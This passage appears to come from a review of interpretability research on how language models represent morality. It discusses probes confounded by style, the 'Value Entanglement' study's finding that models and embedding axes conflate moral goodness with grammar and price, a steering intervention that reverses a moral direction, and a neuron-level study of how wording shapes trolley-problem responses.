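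Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself and not a judgement it has already made. The directions of the two conflicting foundations account for about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction, in nearly equal shares, compared with 4 per cent for foundations that play no part in the dilemma. This shows that the vectors reflect both concerns, but does not rule out that the model has already made a judgement. The other 88 per cent need not represent conflict either, since, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, it probably includes differences in style between short narratives and plain statements.

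Style also affected the original probes. On the dilemmas, the probes for authority and loyalty classified sentences hardly better than chance. Yet the probes' directions ranked the moral sentence in each pair above the neutral one more than 95 per cent of the time. The change of style had shifted the scores, so the old threshold no longer separated moral sentences from neutral ones. The same thing probably happened when classifiers trained on tweets were applied to Reddit comments.

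### Good deeds and good grammar

An axis that separates morally good acts from bad ones may also respond to other kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models confuse moral good with good grammar and high prices. They wrote 17 sentences about actions as good as donating a kidney to a stranger and as bad as attacking a crowded venue, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, the action stays the same but the price of a background object changes. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wears either a $25 Casio or a $39,500 Patek Philippe.

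Separate groups of people rated the 68 sentences in the grammar set for morality and for grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The models gave similar ratings and also rated the objects' economic value. The table shows what the models' ratings of grammar and economic value correlated with.

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices |
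|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22. OLMo 3.1's price ratings had little to do with the price of the object and matched the morality of the action almost perfectly.

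Morality influenced the grammar and price ratings, with almost no influence in the other direction. All the models' moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 or more, and hardly at all with grammar or price. The larger commercial models also kept their grammar and price ratings separate. When Cho and colleagues asked the affected models to reason step by step, the effect on grammar was no longer significant in any of 11 models, and the effect on price remained in only 4 of 19. Most of these models can evidently distinguish the kinds of value, but often don't when they answer without reasoning first.

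### When an axis measures something else

The results for internal vectors and embeddings matter more for moral scores. Cho and colleagues used the anchor method to build a moral axis d, subtracting the average vector of 48 sentences about terrible acts from the average vector of 48 sentences about admirable ones. They scaled d to length 1 and scored each sentence by its position along d. They built axes for grammar and economic value in the same way.

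In two text-embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, the "grammar" axis mostly measured morality. Scores on OpenAI's grammar axis correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.14 with their grammar ratings. For Google's, the correlations were 0.59 and −0.09. Google's moral axis correlated at 0.53 with people's moral ratings but also at 0.33 with their grammar ratings, so its scores would partly reflect how grammatical a sentence is.

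Results also vary by layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores on the economic and moral axes had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. A researcher who looked at only one of these layers would conclude that the model links moral goodness with either high or low value, depending on the layer.

Researchers name an axis after what they hope to measure, which may differ from what it does measure. A high correlation with moral ratings doesn't show that the axis measures morality if the good acts in the test also sound more pleasant, cost more or are described in better sentences. The test texts have to vary these properties independently, as the 68 sentences do for morality and grammar. MoralDirection's user studies did not vary them independently.

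### Morality or pleasantness

Valence could explain the confusion just as well as morality. Cho and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate their original sentences for both, and the two ratings correlated at 1.00, so no analysis of those sentences alone could have separated valence from morality.

They therefore wrote 17 scenarios with no moral content, from sinking into a hot bath on a cold day to finding a dead rat behind a cupboard, and added the same kinds of errors and objects. For grammar, the average correlation across the 11 affected models was 0.18 with pleasantness, compared with 0.37 with morality in the original sentences. Only one of the 11 correlations with pleasantness was significant, but with 68 sentences, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant. The new scenarios may also have been too mild to show the full effect, since a dead rat is much less upsetting than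 a massacre. Pleasantness could explain part of the confusion about grammar, but probably not all of it.

The results for price are less clear. Pleasantness correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality.

In another control, Cho and colleagues added pleasant details to bad acts and unpleasant ones to good acts. This lowered the correlation between valence and morality to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set, again by Claude's ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral ratings still correlated with grammar ratings at 0.30 and with price ratings at 0.46 after a statistical correction for valence. This is good evidence that morality has its own effect in that model, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion that the confusion reflects morality "rather than general affective valence", since valence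 alone had a large effect on its price ratings.

### Reversing the moral direction

To test whether a model uses its moral axis when it rates grammar and price, Cho and colleagues changed the vectors while the model was rating sentences. For a vector x and a moral axis d of length 1, the change is

x′ = x − α × (d · x) × d

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the vector along the moral axis. Setting α = 2 reverses that part, so a moral score of 3 becomes −3, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

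Reversing the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and improved its grammar ratings. It did not affect ratings of animals' sizes or the temperatures of American states. The moral direction therefore influences judgements about grammar and price, and the effect isn't just general damage to the model.

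But simply removing the direction had no reliable effect on moral ratings, which is puzzling. If a price rating were the true price plus some moral influence, removing that influence should work best, and reversing it should only produce the opposite error. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model may store moral information in several places. If so, reversing it in one place could cancel out what remains elsewhere. A single axis would then capture only part of the model's moral information, even if scores along it match people's ratings well.

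### How wording changes the leading neurons

Dasdan and colleagues looked at individual neurons in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the small units inside each layer. They used Transluce, a tool that attaches an AI-written description to each neuron. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words such as "moral" or "harm". They gave the model 54 prompts and ranked the active neurons by how strongly each responded compared with its usual range.

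About 5 per cent of the listed neurons were ethics-related, whatever the kind of prompt. Morality could still play a large part in the model's answers, because a moral direction can combine thousands of neurons with unrelated descriptions. In versions of the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save five, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third, compared with ninth in the other prompts. The difference depends heavily on one neuron, which responds to dilemmas about saving people. If that neuron weren't labelled ethics-related, the typical position in the trolley prompts would be sixth or seventh.

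To study framing, the researchers varied either how the trolley is diverted or who the people are. Some of the top-ranked neurons matched the prompt's wording. A neuron for "override" ranked high when the method was a software command, and one for "junction" when it was a laser sensor. Among neurons without an ethics label, a neuron for pulling levers was in the top five for 7 of the 16 prompts that varied the people, all of which mention a lever, but for only 1 of the 15 that varied the method. However, the position of the first ethics-related neuron did not differ detectably between the two sets of prompts.

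Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that a prompt's wording determines which features dominate, and that the model then forms its answer within that frame. The neuron for levers may respond to the word "lever" without affecting the verdict. It could also be part of sound reasoning, since how something is done can matter morally, as with bribery or deception. Because the measurements combine the prompt with the model's reply, an ethics-related neuron may be reacting to moral words in the reply.

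An exploratory study of one small model can't show which explanation is right. The researchers kept one response per prompt, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. The neuron data and the verdicts also come from different runs. Of the 31 trolley responses, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 made no clear recommendation, but the data don't link these differences to particular neurons. The researchers propose collecting several responses to paraphrases with the same moral content, switching off the features that respond to the wording, and checking whether the verdict changes.
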